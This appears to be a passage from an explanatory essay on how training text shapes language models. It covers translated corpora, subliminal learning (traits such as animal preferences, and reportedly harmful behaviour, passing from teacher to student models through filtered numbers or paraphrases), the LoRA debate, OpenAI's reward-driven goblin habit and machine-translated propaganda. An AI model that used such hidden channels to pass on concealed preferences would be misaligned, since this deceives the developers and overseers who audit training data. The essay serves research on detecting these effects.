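Moral views in a text seem to survive translation. According to *Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation* (2026), programs could identify moral themes such as fairness almost as well in Polish machine translations as in the English originals. On one of the hardest sets of texts, the final difference was 0.006 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. The main exception was authority, which the two cultures express differently. A Polish corpus translated from English is therefore likely to contain English speakers' moral views largely intact, but this doesn't show that a model trained on it would adopt them.

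Researchers have tried to answer that question by giving models surveys designed for people. In 2024 Tao and colleagues found that models' answers resembled those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries, and attributed this to the training text. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) disputes the explanation. If it were right, models trained on other languages should give different answers. But three Qwen2.5 models were trained heavily on Chinese, and their answers still favored self-expression, as those from Western countries typically do. A model trained further on Arabic gave answers that the method could not place on its cultural map. The paper concludes that the Western lean may come from the survey, which consists of ten questions in English.

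There is therefore fairly good evidence that translated text brings in foreign content and leaves gaps in local knowledge, but much weaker evidence that it changes a model's values.

### A love of owls, learned from numbers

In all of these cases, a person reading the training text could find the foreign content, but this is not true of subliminal learning, an effect that Cloud and colleagues reported and named in 2025. They told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything else, then trained a "student", another copy of the same original model, on the rest. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that students chose the owl as their favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than the untrained model did, though they had never seen the instruction about owls. Harmful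 behaviour could also pass through numbers, even after the researchers removed those with negative associations.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, explain how this can happen. The instruction to love owls changes the vectors inside the teacher in a fairly constant way:

shift = average vector with the instruction − average vector without it

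This shift makes the model more likely to name owls and slightly changes which numbers it generates. The student starts with the same weights as the teacher, so it can predict the teacher's numbers better by acquiring the same shift, which also makes it more likely to name owls.

Two experiments support this account. When Blank and colleagues added the student's shift to the original model, that model began to express the preference without any training. When they undid the shift in a trained student, more than half of the effect disappeared.

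The account also explains why the effect rarely passes from one kind of model to another. Different models represent the same idea with different vectors, so numbers that reflect a preference for owls in one model have no such link to owls in another. Blank and colleagues found that a shift taken from OLMo 3 made that model worse at predicting numbers produced by Qwen2.5.

### Does the effect depend on how the student trains?

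In June 2026, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argued that the effect is fragile. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a cheap way to train an existing model further. Full fine-tuning can change every weight in the model. LoRA keeps the original weights W₀ and learns an addition to them:

W = W₀ + (α/r) × B × A

A and B are narrow tables of numbers, and α sets the size of the addition. The rank r is the number of columns in B, which equals the number of rows in A. If W₀ has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, full fine-tuning adjusts 16 million weights, while LoRA with a rank of 8 adjusts only 64,000.

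Nief and colleagues found that preferences transferred best at a middle rank (8 for cats, 64 for eagles) and that the effect disappeared with full fine-tuning. The effect also depended on the system prompt, an instruction placed before the user's message. The researchers trained one student model with Qwen's standard system prompt on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves. When tested with the same prompt, the student named the wolf in 50.4% of its answers, but it did so in only 12.9% with an empty prompt, compared with 8.9% before training.

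Feng, Springer and colleagues replied in November in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026). Nief and colleagues had used the same learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, for every rank, but low ranks need a higher rate. When Feng and colleagues chose the best rate for each rank, middle ranks lost their advantage and students with the lowest ranks picked up the preference most strongly. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model that preferred cats, a student with a rank of 1 named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student.

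So far this agrees with Nief and colleagues about full fine-tuning. But with 500,000 different sequences, full fine-tuning also passed on the preference strongly. Repeating 10,000 sequences 40 times worked much less well. Feng and colleagues suggest that a student with many adjustable weights can memorize a small set of examples, but that with more examples, memorizing becomes harder and adopting the teacher's preference becomes the simpler way to predict them all. LoRA has a similar effect because it leaves the student less capacity to memorize.

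Their results correct the claim that subliminal learning happens only with LoRA, but they don't refute the finding about system prompts, which other work supports. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to prefer owls, then trained a second model on number lists generated by the first, a third on lists from the second, and so on for ten generations. The first model mentioned owls in every answer to questions about choosing an animal, the second in 55.6% and the last in 21.1%. When the researchers removed the standard system prompt, the last models never mentioned owls, but their internal vectors were still shifted in the same direction. A test with one system prompt can therefore miss a preference that another prompt would bring out. The rate of decline may not be typical, because the researchers had picked two of their three starting models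 for producing many usable number lists.

The effect also varies between models. In *Subliminal Steering* (2026), teachers given an instruction like the one about owls passed on a clear preference in only one of the four models tested.

### Could a translator pass on a preference?

Like translators, the teacher models in the experiment by Gisler and colleagues put given content into new words. The researchers told GPT-4.1 nano to love a particular animal and had it paraphrase 1,000 English sentences on subjects such as microscopes. They discarded paraphrases that a second model scored at 0.95 or less out of 1 for faithfulness, as well as any that contained words connected with the animal. Then they trained new copies of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining examples.

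Students of a teacher told to love dolphins chose the dolphin 19.1 percentage points more often than students of a teacher with no such instruction. The difference was 11.1 points for eagles and between 2 and 3 points for elephants and wolves, while the result for owls was too uncertain to count. The preference passed on even when the training sentences were negative about the animal. Students trained on a dolphin-loving teacher's faithful paraphrases of claims like "dolphins are ugly" still chose the dolphin 18.1 points more often.

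Gisler and colleagues kept the meaning of the sentences fixed, so their result is close to direct evidence that wording can carry a preference readers can't see. But they had no people check the paraphrases, and small differences in meaning may have survived. They also tested only one model and only preferences about animals.

The experiment suggests that a translating model could pass on a preference to a student built from the same original model. But developers often translate text with one model and train a different one on it. Gemma 3, for example, translated the text used to train Kunz's small English models from scratch. If Blank and colleagues are right, such students should rarely acquire a preference this way.

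Some related effects do cross between different models. In one method, a model with a hidden instruction helps select examples from an existing collection but writes none of them. Each example pairs a better answer with a worse one. Researchers calculate how much the instruction "You really love owls" increases the model's preference for the better answer, and keep the pairs with the largest increases. A student model trained on these pairs begins to mention owls. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that the effect transfers to different kinds of models. It also presents a program that can recover a description of the hidden trait from the selected data, so influence that readers can't see can sometimes be detected.

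Translation traces are easier to study than subliminal learning. They are in the text, where anyone can count how often *auch* appears, and researchers can link many of them to a known source language. They also pass easily between different models, because a student model only has to imitate the frequencies in its training text. The student learns a style of writing that the text contains, whereas in subliminal learning a student trains on numbers and changes its answers about animals.

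Stylistic traces and hidden influence can still occur together. In *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a student that acquired its teacher's preference for pandas also picked up some of the teacher's wording. With animal names removed, its descriptions were closer to the teacher's than a comparison student's were in 168 cases, further away in 71, and tied in 95. Here the style was a sign of a shared preference, but the experimenters had installed that preference themselves and knew what to look for. Nothing comparable links translationese to any particular preference.

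### OpenAI's goblins

A harmless-looking verbal habit can still reveal something about how a model was trained. From GPT-5.1 onward, OpenAI's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward in training, not to a foreign language or a web trend.

After the launch of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175%. OpenAI later noticed that much of this came from "Nerdy", an optional playful personality that produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. On average, a Nerdy response therefore contained about 78 times as many mentions of goblins as other responses did.

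OpenAI then compared answers that mentioned the creatures with answers to the same tasks that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. During training, mentions rose at nearly the same relative rate in answers written with and without the Nerdy instruction, although the reward applied only to those written with it. Some of the model's answers then became training examples, which strengthened the habit.

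OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training and still had the habit, so the company added an instruction against it in its coding tool Codex.

Users could see the goblins, which were harmless, but they could not see that a reward for one optional style had changed the model's answers to everyone. A reward could spread a bias in the model's judgements by the same route, and that would be harder to notice. Explaining a tic like this also takes a lot of evidence. OpenAI had the rewards, the training data and the usage figures, which outsiders lack when they try to explain a phrase like "I will catch you steadily".

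### Propaganda in translation

Some foreign influence on chatbots comes from the content of texts, regardless of their wording. Networks of state-linked websites publish the same political articles in many languages, largely through machine translation. Audits have found that chatbots sometimes repeat false claims from these sites or cite the sites as sources. The audits report different rates, and the risk seems greatest on subjects with little reliable reporting. Many chatbots also search the web before they answer, so a false claim may come from a page they have just found rather than from their training text.

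In these cases the influence comes from the content. A false claim misleads readers just as much when it is well written, and a better translation would only make its origin harder to guess. Clumsy phrasing can give investigators a clue, but many harmless pages are machine-translated too, including shopping sites and advice for boat owners. A developer who filtered out everything that sounded translated would lose much of this harmless text and keep any well-written propaganda.

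### How to test for influence

To find out whether the source of the training text changes a model's judgements, researchers would have to vary the source while keeping the style and the topics the same. Suppose they trained three copies of one model on Swedish articles about housing, work and health, and then asked questions whose answers differ between Sweden and the United States. With made-up numbers, the results might be:

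| Training text | Source | Style | Answers that assume American rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| American articles translated into Swedish | American | Translated | 30% |
| Swedish articles translated into English and back | Swedish | Translated | 12% |
| Swedish articles left as they were | Swedish | Native | 10% |

The first two models both learned from translated text, so the 18-point difference between them comes from the source. The last two learned from the same articles, and the 2-point difference between them comes from the style. Researchers should also check that a classifier can't tell the first two sets of articles apart by their style. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as small as 2 points, researchers would need about 3,800 independent answers from each model.

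This test would show whether foreign assumptions come with the text, but the American articles might state those assumptions openly. To look for influence that the wording doesn't show, researchers would also have to keep the content the same. They could tell one copy of a translation model to favour landlords, give another copy no such instruction, and have both translate the same documents. After removing any translation that changed the meaning, they would train a student model on each set and ask both students to judge disputes between landlords and tenants. This would repeat the experiment by Gisler and colleagues with translations instead of paraphrases, and with a more important judgement than a favourite animal. Researchers could build some students from the same original model as the translator and others from a different one, to see how far the influence can spread.

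Researchers should also ask their questions under several system prompts, since a preference can appear under one and not another, and use open questions in Swedish as well as multiple-choice surveys in English. *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (2025) suggests comparing answers across languages too. The study changed models' political opinions and then tested the models in several languages, on the reasoning that a model has separate opinions for each language if only its English answers change. Similarly, a model trained on the landlord's translations might favour landlords only when it answers in Swedish, and an audit in English would then miss the preference.
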